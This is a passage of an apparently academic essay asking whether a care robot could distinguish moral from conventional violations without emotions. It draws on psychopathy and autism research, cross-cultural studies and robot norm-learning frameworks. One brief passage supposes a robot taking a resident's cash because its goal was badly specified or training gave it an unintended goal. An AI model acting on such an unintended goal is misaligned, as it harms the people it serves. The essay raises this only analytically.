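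Others take the answers at face value. Levy mentions the possibility that for psychopaths all norms are moral ones. In work from 2007 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he had written that for them all offences are "merely conventional", so the same twenty prisoners' answers have been used to support two incompatible accounts. The philosopher Victor Kumar takes a middle position, arguing that psychopaths have an incomplete grasp of moral concepts and make what he calls "proto moral judgments".

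Blair's version of the task also relied heavily on ratings of seriousness, and the philosopher David Shoemaker doubts that these ratings identify moral violations. A breach of convention can be more serious than a moral wrong. Levy gives the example of pinching someone, which hurts but is plausibly less serious than parking across the entrance to a freeway at rush hour. Shoemaker cites a study in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose moral and conventional violations that children considered equally serious. The children did not treat the two kinds differently, and if anything judged the conventional rules more obligatory. The study is a 2002 conference paper and so only weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the apparent ability to tell moral from conventional violations may be an ability to tell serious violations from minor ones.

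### What the forced choice measured

In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues modified the task to try to remove offenders' incentive to look reformed. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders a list of violations, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to decide which half. They measured psychopathy with the revised version of Robert Hare's checklist, the standard instrument, and two other tests. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on the task, and Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

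This study had more than five times as many participants as Blair's, so it is a serious challenge to his result. But the forced-choice format also changes what the task measures. Suppose an experimenter describes four incidents in the care home: a theft, a shove, the use of a first name and the wearing of slippers at dinner. She says that two of the four would be wrong whatever the rules were. A participant who thinks all four are absolutely forbidden has to pick two, and so does one who thinks none of them matters. Either can succeed by noticing that the theft and the shove belong together. Participants cannot give the answer that Blair's psychopathic offenders gave, which was to condemn everything.

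Levy also argues that Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked offenders to predict what normal people would think, whereas Blair asked them whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without a rule against it. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will call sinful without believing that any of them is a sin, and a psychopathic offender may be able to do the same for his own society. Levy argues that such a person lacks moral knowledge, because knowledge requires belief. He predicts that if researchers find the right questions and remove the incentive to impress, psychopaths will say that some of the rules they can identify do not bind them.

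Levy's objection is encouraging for the care robot's first task, which is to sort incidents as residents and staff would. Levy thinks the offenders did something similar by predicting how other people would sort them. Intelligence accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the offenders' answers, which Levy finds unsurprising because intelligence helps people pick up patterns in how others use words. But nobody will tell the robot that exactly half of the week's incidents are moral violations, and there might be no theft for months. The study therefore shows less about whether a robot could classify incidents one at a time.

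The finding about total scores should also be interpreted carefully, because the checklist measures much more than emotion. According to Nerantzi's *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025), its twenty items include shallow feelings and a lack of remorse, but also impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and having had many short marriages. An offender could score highly partly because of how he has lived. Levy notes that when Aharoni and colleagues looked at the emotional part of the checklist separately, higher scores did predict worse performance. He suggests that offenders who couldn't answer by reasoning alone relied on their own reactions, which misled them. This is compatible with emotion helping people in difficult cases without being necessary in easy ones.

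Research on younger offenders is similarly mixed. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders (2010)* compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low scores. When the usual rules applied, the groups did not differ in how well they made the distinction. The high-scoring boys tended to regard both kinds of violation as more permissible than the low-scoring boys did, so they erred in the opposite direction from Blair's adults. Levy adds that adolescents high in psychopathy could not reliably use authority independence to decide what was moral, which suggests that they had learned which acts people call moral in some other way.

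There is evidence that psychopathy affects narrower kinds of judgment. Levy cites studies in which psychopaths scored lower on questions about harm and fairness but normally, or nearly so, on questions about authority, loyalty and purity. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* studied members of the public and, unlike earlier research, separated judgments about causing physical harm from judgments about causing emotional distress. It found that psychopathy affects some of these judgments and argues that standard moral dilemmas miss the effect because people can answer them from abstract principles. A care robot would meet many cases in which one person distresses another. Someone who knows that theft is wrong might still fail to see why it matters that a visitor frightened a resident for fun.

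Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used the moral/conventional task and five other tests, and concluded in 2013 that any deficits psychopaths may have in moral judgment are much subtler than their behavior would suggest. Eggers examined the research on psychopaths and other evidence, and found no compelling case that emotions are necessary for moral judgment. But psychopathy is a poor test of the strongest version of the claim that they are necessary. People with psychopathy have reduced empathy and guilt, and may have felt enough of both in childhood to learn to make moral judgments, which a robot would have to learn without either.

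### Autistic people and two kinds of empathy

In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral agency can rest on reason. Many people explain the amoral behavior of psychopaths by their lack of empathy. But Kennett observed that researchers have also described autism as involving a lack of empathy, and autistic people are not generally amoral. Many try hard to work out what they ought to do and then to do it. A lack of empathy therefore can't fully explain the amorality of psychopaths. Kennett thought that the moral thinking of autistic people fits Kant's account of morality better than Hume's, which gives sympathy a central role. In Kant's account, a moral agent acts from a concern to do what reason requires.

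Results from Turiel's task support one part of her case. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reviews several studies and reports that autistic people distinguish moral from conventional violations. However, they give poorer justifications than other people, and they don't rate moral violations as more serious than acts that are merely disgusting, such as drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party. A participant who answered this way about the care home would rate the incident with Bill's water glass and the theft as equally serious, but would still pass the usual test.

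Whether this shows morality working without empathy depends on what "empathy" means. Nerantzi separates a cognitive part (the ability to represent what someone else has in mind), an affective part (sharing the other person's feelings), and a motivational part (some inclination to help). According to Margoni and Surian, autism impairs the cognitive part and spares the affective one. Autistic people may find it hard to tell why a resident is upset, but seeing that she is upset affects them. People with psychopathy show roughly the reverse pattern, since they are good at recognizing what others think and feel but are less moved by it.

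If that is correct, autistic people are not an example of moral judgment without feeling, and a follower of Hume can cite them as evidence as well as Kennett can. Margoni and Surian argue that emotional empathy is part of what enables autistic children to make basic moral judgments. In one study, autistic schoolchildren judged a wrong act more harshly if it made the victim cry, whereas other children did not. They weren't simply reacting to tears, since in another experiment autistic children distinguished a distressed victim from someone who was upset but not a victim. Kennett might still be right in the narrower claim that people can be conscientious moral agents without reading other minds quickly and accurately. That would be a significant result, but the ability a robot most obviously lacks is the ability to feel.

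Difficulty understanding other minds matters more when a person's intentions don't match the outcome. Margoni and Surian describe a study in which autistic children aged 4 to 14 did not distinguish between someone who missed a meeting because he cancelled without saying so and someone whose bus broke down. In other research, autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly than other adults did. These results are averages across tasks that rely on short stories, and some studies found that autistic children do blame intentional harm more than accidental harm. Still, the results suggest that passing Turiel's task doesn't guarantee sound moral judgments. For example, an observer who ignored what people believe would consider a visitor a thief for picking up the wrong purse by mistake.

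*Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* found that autistic and non-autistic children evaluated violations similarly across five areas of morality. The autistic children were more likely to recommend punishment for relatively minor violations, and the two groups differed somewhat in their reasoning and in the emotions the stories aroused. The study presents its findings as a challenge to claims that autistic people have limited moral agency, and it would be a mistake to conclude that their moral sense is defective.

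A better test of whether feeling is necessary would be to study people with very little emotion but otherwise ordinary abilities. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* turns from psychopathy to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. But people with alexithymia may still have emotions, so even they would not be a human equivalent of the robot.

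### The comparison between psychopaths and AI systems

Journalists have written headlines announcing that all AIs are psychopaths, and in 2018 they reported on "Norman", supposedly the first psychopathic AI. Nerantzi asks what the comparison gets right. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that there was a whole range of emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". An AI system that describes grief fluently seems to be in a similar position.

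Nerantzi considers AI agents and psychopaths both rational but amoral. They can choose effective means to their ends but lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She limits the comparison to psychopaths who plan carefully and control their impulses, and to AI agents that engineers have designed to achieve assigned goals as well as possible. She says the two differ in that psychopaths are conscious humans who could in principle have moral emotions, whereas there is not enough evidence that any AI system can feel anything. She adds that AI agents can't choose or reassess their goals as freely as people can.

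The experiments support parts of this comparison. Psychopathy involves reduced guilt and empathy rather than a complete absence of them. It also gives reason to distinguish the ability to classify wrongs from the motivation to avoid them. An offender with psychopathy may classify violations about as well as other prisoners and still have committed serious ones. Likewise, a care robot's score on Turiel's task would be weak evidence of whether it would leave the purse alone.

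The evidence is much weaker for the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral violations from conventional ones. Blair's psychopathic offenders said that no authority could permit either kind, yet Nerantzi cites Blair's research when writing that for psychopaths all violations are conventional. Later studies of adults and adolescents mostly found that psychopathy made little difference to the basic distinction. The research on psychopaths therefore doesn't support the inference that a machine without guilt will be unable to draw it.

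"Amoral" also suggests selfishness, which can make the comparison misleading. Nerantzi describes the shared type as rationally self-interested, but an AI agent of the kind she has in mind pursues whatever goal its designers give it. A psychopathic visitor might take the cash because he wants to spend it, but the care robot has nothing to buy. If it took the money, the more likely explanation would be that someone had specified its goal badly, or that its training had given it a goal nobody intended. Engineers would need to look for different warning signs than psychiatrists do.

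More generally, it is hard to draw conclusions about machines from people whose emotions work unusually. Nerantzi recounts the case of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A tumor damaged Elliot's frontal lobe, and after surgery he was emotionally numb and could not make trivial decisions, such as choosing a time for a doctor's appointment. Damasio suspected that without emotion Elliot could no longer assign different values to his options. The case is good evidence that people use emotion when they make decisions. Yet ordinary scheduling software can choose an appointment time because a programmer has given it another way to rank the options. Similarly, even proof that people need guilt or compassion to tell theft from bad manners would leave open whether a robot could use something else.

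## Sorting violations by reasoning about harm and authority

The most obvious substitute for feeling is reasoning about who gets hurt. Turiel rarely mentioned anything else when he explained how children recognize moral violations. If he is roughly right, a designer could try to give a robot the same reasoning without the feelings.

### From a victim's pain to a judgment

Turiel's main example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, is set in a nursery school. A boy wants the swing that another child is using, so he pushes the child off and hits him. A girl who sees this connects the victim's pain to pain she has felt, and considers whether the attacker had a valid reason. Then she compares what happened with the same scene without the attack. She judges the imagined scene more desirable because the victim is unharmed, and infers that people ought not to hit each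 other. She doesn't need to have heard of a rule against hitting to reach this conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account leaves a lot unexplained. Turiel doesn't say how the girl knows which reasons are valid, or why she prefers the outcome in which another child is unharmed. Her conclusion that hitting is wrong also doesn't follow from her premise that it would be better if the child were unharmed. It would have been better if it hadn't rained on the school picnic, but nobody infers from this that somebody did wrong. She must be relying on some further premise, but it is unclear what it is or where she got it. It is also unclear why deciding that hitting is wrong would lead her to say that a teacher's permission makes no difference.

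These gaps matter less to an engineer than to a psychologist. Nichols would fill some of them with feeling, because he thinks the sight of suffering upsets the girl. An engineer can instead supply a premise, such as that nobody may make another person worse off without a good reason, and give examples of good reasons. The engineer could program the premise as a fixed rule or build it into a system that learns its other norms from people. The robot could use it to sort violations even though, unlike children on Turiel's account, it would not have discovered for itself that suffering matters.

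The robot would still lack the girl's experience of pain, which helps her work out what the blow did to the victim. It would need to learn that a broken hip can end an elderly person's independence, or that having no spending money can be humiliating even for someone whose meals are free. People know an enormous number of such facts, partly because they have bodies and have been short of money, and no single premise can replace all that knowledge.

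### Harm that depends on a convention

Breaches of convention can hurt people too, so the robot also has to check whether an act would still cause harm if the custom changed. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin based a 2014 study on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call some acts intrinsically harmful and contrast them with acts whose harm depends on norms that people could agree to change. Torturing a puppy would still hurt it if the whole community approved, while wearing pajamas to school would no longer upset anyone or disrupt anything if everyone thought it was fine.

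Harm that depends on a convention can still be very serious. Driving on the left in the United States can kill people, but only because everyone else drives on the right. The care home might keep insulin in a blue tray and sedatives in a white one. The colors are arbitrary, but a visitor who swapped the trays could kill somebody. A robot that ignored every harm that depends on a convention would ignore the swapped trays, so it must judge how serious a harm is separately from whether it depends on a convention.

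A person has to set aside her own customs and imagine others to tell the two kinds of harm apart. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suspected that some people do this more readily than others. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

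In the main study, 572 American adults judged several stories and then took the test. People with low scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to the office would be wrong even in a country where everyone had agreed that it was OK. Scores made no difference to judgments of a student who sells counterfeit concert tickets. We would expect this pattern if the test measures willingness to imagine other customs, because a change of custom removes the harm done by the pajamas but leaves the ticket buyers cheated. However, the correlation for the pajamas was only about −0.14, and in a smaller second sample it was too weak to distinguish from chance, so reflectiveness explains little of why people differ. Still, the result suggests that telling moral violations from breaches of etiquette is partly a reasoning skill, which a robot might have without feeling anything.

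### Five questions

A designer could turn these ideas into a procedure. When somebody objects to an act, or the robot sees an act that breaks a rule it knows, the robot asks:

1. Does the act make anyone else worse off, treat them unfairly or violate their rights?
2. Would it still do so if everyone accepted acts of this kind?
3. Would permission from the relevant authority remove the wrong?
4. Would the consent of the person affected remove it?
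5. Would the act also be wrong in a place with different rules?

The questions about authority and other places come from Turiel's task, and the question about general acceptance comes from the distinction between the two kinds of harm. Turiel's task doesn't ask about consent, but the robot needs to, because of cases like that of the niece who took her aunt's money at her aunt's request. If an act leaves only the person who does it worse off, as when the resident crosses a wet floor without her walking frame, the matter is prudential and the robot can skip the other questions.

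| Question | Cash from the purse | First name | Ugly poster | Spitting in the glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone else worse off or wronged? | Yes, the resident loses money | Perhaps, she feels belittled | No, though people dislike the look of it | Perhaps, it disgusts other diners |
| Would they be if everyone accepted it? | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Would the director's permission remove the wrong? | No | Yes | No, it would still be ugly | Probably |
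| Would consent remove it? | Yes, the owner's | Yes, the resident's | No, it would still be ugly | Yes, if all the diners agreed |
| Is it wrong under different rules? | Yes | No | It is just as ugly there | Probably not |
| Classification | Moral | Conventional | Aesthetic | Conventional, with some doubt |

The director's permission can't make it acceptable for the visitor to take the cash, but the owner's consent can. The robot can infer from this that the visitor has wronged the owner in particular, and that it should ask the owner if it isn't sure what happened.

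The table's answer for the water glass differs from the one Nichols's participants tended to give. A robot that reasons from harm would find that the other diners are disgusted, then have to guess whether diners would still be disgusted in a place where everyone spat in their own glasses. It should record its answer as uncertain. If the diner had spat into a shared jug, the robot could be more confident, because germs would spread even if everyone accepted the practice.

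### What the robot must already know

To answer the question about harm, the robot has to know whose purse it is, whether the visitor is stealing the cash or fetching it, and what losing it would mean to the owner. It also needs some knowledge of rights. Suppose a visitor reads a resident's diary and puts it back, and she never finds out. She may be no worse off, yet he has wronged her, and a robot that looked only for damage would miss this. Designers can describe many kinds of damage without moral language, but they can't easily describe unfairness and rights that way. They have to tell the robot what rights people have, or at least give it enough examples to learn from. The procedure therefore relies on moral knowledge from the start and adds a way to apply it to new incidents.

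When the robot asks whether an act would still be wrong if everyone accepted it, it should change only people's acceptance of that act. For theft, it should imagine that people still use money but accept taking it from each other's purses. The resident would still be twenty dollars short. If the robot instead imagined that people no longer accepted banknotes as money, the notes would be worthless, and it might wrongly conclude that stealing them is just a breach of convention. The robot needs the same care when comparing places. In a home where the residents keep their spending money in a shared box, taking twenty dollars from the box might be fine, but that home differs from this one in who owns the money, and it may be just as strict about theft.

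To judge whether permission matters, the robot has to know what each authority controls. The director can change how staff and visitors address residents, but she can't permit anyone to take what is in their purses. Consent is even harder to judge, since a resident may say yes because she is confused by dementia or frightened of her son. The robot would have to know whether she understood the request and was free to refuse.

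The robot's answer also depends on how it describes the act. If it asks about "calling a resident Margaret", the harm disappears once everyone uses first names. If the visitor used the name to humiliate her, the robot should ask about "humiliating a resident", and a change in naming customs would make no difference, since he could humiliate her in some other way. Similarly, putting insulin in a white medicine tray breaches a convention, but knowingly exposing a patient to the wrong drug is a moral violation, whatever the color code. The robot can't determine which description to use from the questions in the sequence. A sensible rule would be to include what the person knew and intended, and to use the more serious description if the evidence supports both.

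The five answers may also be less independent when they come from a robot. When a person says that a theft would be wrong even with permission, and then that it would be wrong abroad, her second answer gives some further evidence of how she thinks. But a robot might work out all five answers from one estimate of who would be harmed. If that estimate is wrong, the answers will all be wrong and still agree, so a designer shouldn't treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

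### Telling bad taste from bad manners

If the robot finds that nobody is harmed or wronged, or that the harm depends wholly on a custom, it still has to separate manners from taste. It can ask whether the act broke a rule or a shared expectation about how to behave, and then whether the objection would disappear if the group dropped that rule. The custom about surnames is a matter of manners, because nobody would have reason to object if the home abolished it. The objection to the poster is a matter of taste, because the home has no rule about posters and a new rule permitting them would not make this one less ugly.

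The order of the questions matters because a robot that asks about harm first separates the poster from the theft, whereas Turiel's scoring rule would put them in the same category.

Some objections concern both manners and taste. A resident who comes to dinner in filthy orange slippers may break the dress code and also spoil the look of the room. Changing the dress code would resolve only the first complaint, so the robot should record both. The procedure can sort a complaint about ugliness, but the robot can't use it to judge what is ugly. If nobody has objected to the poster, the robot needs another source of information about the residents' taste, though leaving the matter alone is probably wiser.

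### Different beliefs about what causes harm

Two people can ask the same questions and disagree because they hold different beliefs about the world. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues questioned Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood near the University of Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. But the Indian participants considered both cases serious, and answered the follow-up questions as people do about moral violations.

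Shweder concluded that morality in Bhubaneswar extends well beyond harm, justice and rights. Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indian participants saw harm in the violations. The participants believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite, so eating it might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this interpretation, the two groups applied the same moral standard but held different beliefs about souls and fish.

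The reply shows that a theory based on harm can accommodate the Indian answers, but the beliefs about harm may not have come first. People might already accept a prohibition and then come to believe in a harm that justifies it.

The robot's practical difficulty is deciding whose beliefs to use. Suppose a widow from Bhubaneswar moves into the care home, and her son objects when a visitor brings her fried fish. A robot that relied only on its American designer's beliefs would find no victim and dismiss the objection as a matter of custom. To understand why the son is so upset, it needs to answer the questions about harm and authority using his beliefs. But it shouldn't take away the widow's plate, because what she eats is her decision, and she may want the fish. The robot has to keep its prediction of how someone will classify an act separate from its own assessment of the act's effects.

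### Wrongs without victims

Turiel's reply to Shweder works only if the people who condemn an act think it harms someone. To find out whether they do, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias wrote stories in 1993 about acts meant to be shocking but harmless. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it for dinner. The researchers asked people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife whether the acts hurt anyone.

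The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants in Recife, the poorest and least westernized of the three cities, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral violations. Participants in Porto Alegre fell in between. But social class mattered much more than location. In all three cities, people of lower socioeconomic status moralized these acts more than wealthier people did.

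Haidt's version of the task differed from Turiel's in ways that weaken the comparison. He asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, which Turiel's colleagues reject as a test for moral violations because people punish breaches of convention too. He also didn't ask about authority. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin later suggested that the poorer participants found it harder to imagine different customs, since other research has linked poverty to worse performance on reasoning tests. But they didn't compare richer and poorer participants themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises skepticism. Their suggestion would be a bad reason for a robot to discount a poorer resident's objections.

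A study from Mongolia came closer to Turiel's method. Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016), in *Are there different moral domains?*, analyzed the answers of 266 people recruited at three universities in Ulan Bator. Each participant read two short stories. Those who judged an act wrong then said whether it would still be wrong if an authority they trusted said otherwise, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Participants also said whether the act hurt or was unfair to anyone. The table gives the results for six of the twelve acts. The last column covers participants who answered both follow-up questions by saying the act would still be wrong, except a few whose answers about harm or unfairness are missing.

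| Act | Judged it wrong | Still wrong despite authority and in another country | Of these, saw neither harm nor unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 41 of 43 | 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Eating one's own dead dog | 37 of 47 | 25 | 3 of 23 |
| Relieving oneself in a Buddhist temple | 35 of 47 | 29 | 3 of 28 |
| Cutting up the national flag to clean a toilet | 40 of 42 | 34 | 14 of 30 |
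| Eating noodles with one's hands at school | 27 of 41 | 18 | 13 of 17 |
| Calling a new professor by the informal "you" | 35 of 41 | 23 | 6 of 23 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this study as evidence that people moralize many acts that they themselves call harmless, but the figures support this less strongly than that summary suggests. Most participants who moralized eating the dog or using the temple as a toilet thought the act was harmful or unfair. The flag looks like a better example, but Berniūnas and colleagues warn that some participants may have pictured a Mongolian abroad still cutting up a Mongolian flag. The noodles are perhaps the clearest case, but that case rests on thirteen people. The study does show that a harm-based procedure would misclassify some Mongolians' judgments about both table manners and sacred objects.

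The informal "you" is much like the care home's second case. More than half of the participants who read about the professor treated the student's words as a moral violation, and most of those saw harm or unfairness in them. An elderly Mongolian resident might well feel the same if a visitor she didn't know called her by her first name. The robot's table would classify the visitor's words as a breach of custom, and she would think that classification was wrong.

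Evidence from China suggests that the categories themselves may depend partly on culture. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) presented 21 stories to 566 participants, mostly students at a university in Shenyang, with each person reading three. Participants had strong convictions about harm and unfairness, but also about failing to revere parents and about behavior that is *bu wenming*, roughly "uncultured". Seeing an act as uncultured was the best single predictor that a participant would call it wrong regardless of where it happened or what respected people thought of it. Harm and unfairness also predicted this answer.

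Translators usually render "moral" as *daode*, but the match is poor. Berniūnas and colleagues trace *daode* to a Confucian ideal of proper conduct that includes civilized manners and even the aesthetics of decorum. They also describe earlier research by Emma Buchtel and colleagues, who found that Chinese speakers apply *bu daode*, the supposed equivalent of "immoral," more readily to spitting in the street than to killing. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, found that typical examples of immoral and uncultured behavior differ much more in American English than typical examples of *bu daode* and *bu wenming* behavior do in Chinese. How readily people apply a word to an act is a poor measure of how serious they think the act is, so these findings don't show that Chinese speakers think spitting is worse than murder. A robot would, however,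 misunderstand a Chinese resident if it asked her whether the diner's behavior was *bu daode* and took her yes as a report of harm.

### Whipping, spanking and slavery

If the procedure works at all, it should work for acts that obviously hurt somebody. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noted that researchers had tested this almost entirely with schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair. They surveyed 1,635 adults online and included harms that adults commit. Each participant judged two versions of one act. For example, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when this was common practice, or in 2004. Many participants thought the whipping was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004.

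Permission from an authority also affected participants' judgments. In one story, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations. Fifty-eight percent of participants said this was OK if his superiors allowed it, compared with 9 percent if they had forbidden it. For a teacher who spanks a disruptive child, the figures were 44 and 5 percent. Even pulling hair was accepted more often with permission, by 14 percent compared with 4 percent. Kelly and colleagues concluded that many people don't treat rules against harm as independent of authority. Their evidence on slavery is less striking, as only 11 percent accepted it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent in the American South.

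The survey also counts against Nichols's emotion-based alternative, which predicts that people will extend a rule to other places if breaking it arouses strong feelings. The researchers assumed that eating dead relatives at a funeral would arouse such feelings, yet 74 percent of participants accepted the practice in foreign cultures, while only 56 percent accepted it in Northern California.

In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) object that many participants probably thought the harm in these stories was justified as training or punishment. They think people judge a harmful act wrong everywhere, and regardless of authority, when they see it as unjust or as a violation of basic rights. Berniūnas and colleagues illustrate the idea with two dentists, one who hurts a patient to fix his teeth and another who hurts him to take his gold tooth.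 The Mongolian data modestly support this view. Participants who thought an act was unfair were somewhat more likely to call it wrong regardless of authority and place, whereas seeing it as harmful made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for perceived unfairness.

The objection shows that the robot's question about permission is ambiguous. The director's permission makes first names acceptable because her rule was the only thing against them. A doctor's authorization can make a painful injection acceptable because it indicates that the treatment is worth the pain. Permission changes the verdict in both cases, but only the use of first names is a matter of convention. The robot therefore has to ask *why* permission matters. If it matters because it provides a justification for hurting someone, the issue is still moral, and the robot should check the justification.

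Daniel Fessler, who had worked on the internet survey, led a 2015 study that left out cases of justified harm. He and his colleagues went to seven societies, five of them small-scale, and told participants seven stories of clear injustice, such as a rape and a man battering his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that an important person had approved it, or that it happened long ago or far away. In all seven societies, the ratings became less severe. The researchers argued that people evolved to condemn wrongs mostly to manage their standing in their own community, so distant wrongs and locally approved ones trouble them less.

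Piazza and Sousa reanalyzed the answers and found that most people had not changed their minds about whether the acts were bad. Depending on the society and the question, 77 to 98 percent of those who first called an act bad or extremely bad still did so. Piazza and Sousa doubt that a shift from "extremely bad" to "bad" means very much.

In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied that their theory required only that people condemn distant wrongs less, not that they approve of them. On average, participants who judged an act less harshly outnumbered those who judged it more harshly by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one when the act happened long ago and eleven to one when it happened far away. The researchers also repeated their analysis with only two categories, bad and not bad, as their critics preferred. The pattern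 held across the seven societies together and in six of the seven separately.

Both sides can be right about the data, because they are answering different questions. The reanalysis shows that approval and distance seldom change whether people condemn a serious injustice, which is reassuring for someone designing a robot to classify violations. The reply shows that approval and distance often change how strongly people condemn it. That is a reason not to infer the kind of violation from its severity, since people may judge the same assault less severely when it happened in another country.

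### Whether "moral judgment" names one kind of thing

These disputes involve a more basic question about what the robot is supposed to detect. Gold is a natural kind. People once identified it by color and weight, and scientists later discovered the features that make it gold. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such discoveries can tell us what a word like "gold" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers have suggested "moral judgment" works the same way. Psychologists would begin with obvious examples, such as judgments about hitting and stealing, and look for features that these share and other judgments lack. Turiel may have found two such features, authority independence and generalizability.

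For this to work, the features have to occur together reliably, and for a reason. Occasional exceptions would not matter, and Victor Kumar, who defends a version of the view, allows for them. Schoolyard offences fit the pattern well in studies of people of many nationalities and ages. The adult crimes fit less well, though the critics have plausible explanations for some of the misfits. Psychologists also haven't tested many acts that people around the world take very seriously, including blasphemy, marrying a cousin and speaking ill of the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open, and that seems right. The evidence shows that people's answers tend to cluster, but it is too narrow to show that every moral judgment fits the pattern.

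If moral judgment turns out not to be a single natural kind, it has no correct boundary for the robot to find, and the designer has to choose one. Turiel's team faced a similar choice in 1991, when they asked American students about incest. A substantial number said that it was wrong whatever the law and in other countries too, but they appealed to custom, religion or what is natural and didn't mention harm. The usual scoring would count these as moral judgments. Although Turiel had written with Shweder and Nancy Much in 1981 that the meaning of "morality" is "discovered, not stipulated", he and his colleagues said they preferred to keep the word for judgments about harm, fairness and rights.

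A designer who makes the same choice should say so, and she has several others to make. She must decide whether being offended or disgusted counts as being worse off. Counting it would make the robot treat much of etiquette as potentially moral, but excluding it would make the robot dismiss some real distress. She must also decide whether the dead have interests and so can be wronged. Suppose a visitor mocks a resident who died last week, and nobody who cared about the resident hears it. The robot can't use the procedure to determine whether this wrongs anyone until the designer has made that decision about the dead.

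The designer also needs a policy for conflicting answers. One option is to have the robot store its answers to the five questions and treat "moral" and "conventional" as rough summaries of them. In one of the studies that didn't fit Turiel's pattern, Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that no authority could make it acceptable to break certain religious rules, but they didn't apply those rules everywhere. An Orthodox resident might believe that he must not eat pork, whatever the director permits, but not mind when the man beside him does. A robot that had to choose between the two labels would misrepresent his view. With the separate answers, it could determine that the director's permission doesn't make pork acceptable for him, and that it has no reason to stop his neighbor from eating it.

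## Learning the distinction from people's instructions, behavior and reactions

The care robot has to learn the home's local rules from the people who live and work there, by listening to what they say, watching what they do and noticing how they react when somebody breaks a rule. It could not work out just by reasoning about harm, for example, that this home uses surnames. A designer might hope the robot could also learn from these people which rules are moral.

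### What a norm is

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), divide the moral competence a robot would need into five elements: a system of norms, a vocabulary for talking about them, the ability to judge violations, the ability to make decisions that respect norms, and the ability to communicate with people about all of these. A robot can have some of these without others, so one that judged violations well might still be bad at deciding what to do about them. Malle and Scheutz discuss emotion as part of judging violations, but they say that no compelling evidence shows it to be necessary.

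*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to take or not take an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't demand that others do, so this is only a widespread preference. Waiting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other.

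To make the definition usable by a computer, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write each norm as a list of five entries:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is the norm's force, or how strongly people demand or forbid the action. It can range from −1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for actions people only permit, to +1 for the strictest requirements. P is the norm's prevalence, or how far the community complies with it.

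In the care home, the rule against using first names might have a force of −0.5 and a prevalence of 95 percent, while the rule against stealing might have a force of −1 and a prevalence of 99 percent. These numbers are invented, but real ones wouldn't show which rule is moral either, because none of the five entries records that. The robot can't infer whether a rule is moral from its force, because the rule about which tray holds the insulin could be as strict as the rule against stealing and still be a convention.

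Norms depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and asked them to type either what people are supposed to do there or what they aren't allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

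A prohibition that applies in many places isn't necessarily moral. Generalizability is one of Turiel's criteria, but it depends on a rule holding in other communities, which a robot can't infer from seeing it hold in many rooms. The custom about surnames applies in the lounge, the dining room and the garden, but a robot that never leaves the home can't observe that the home across the street has a different custom.

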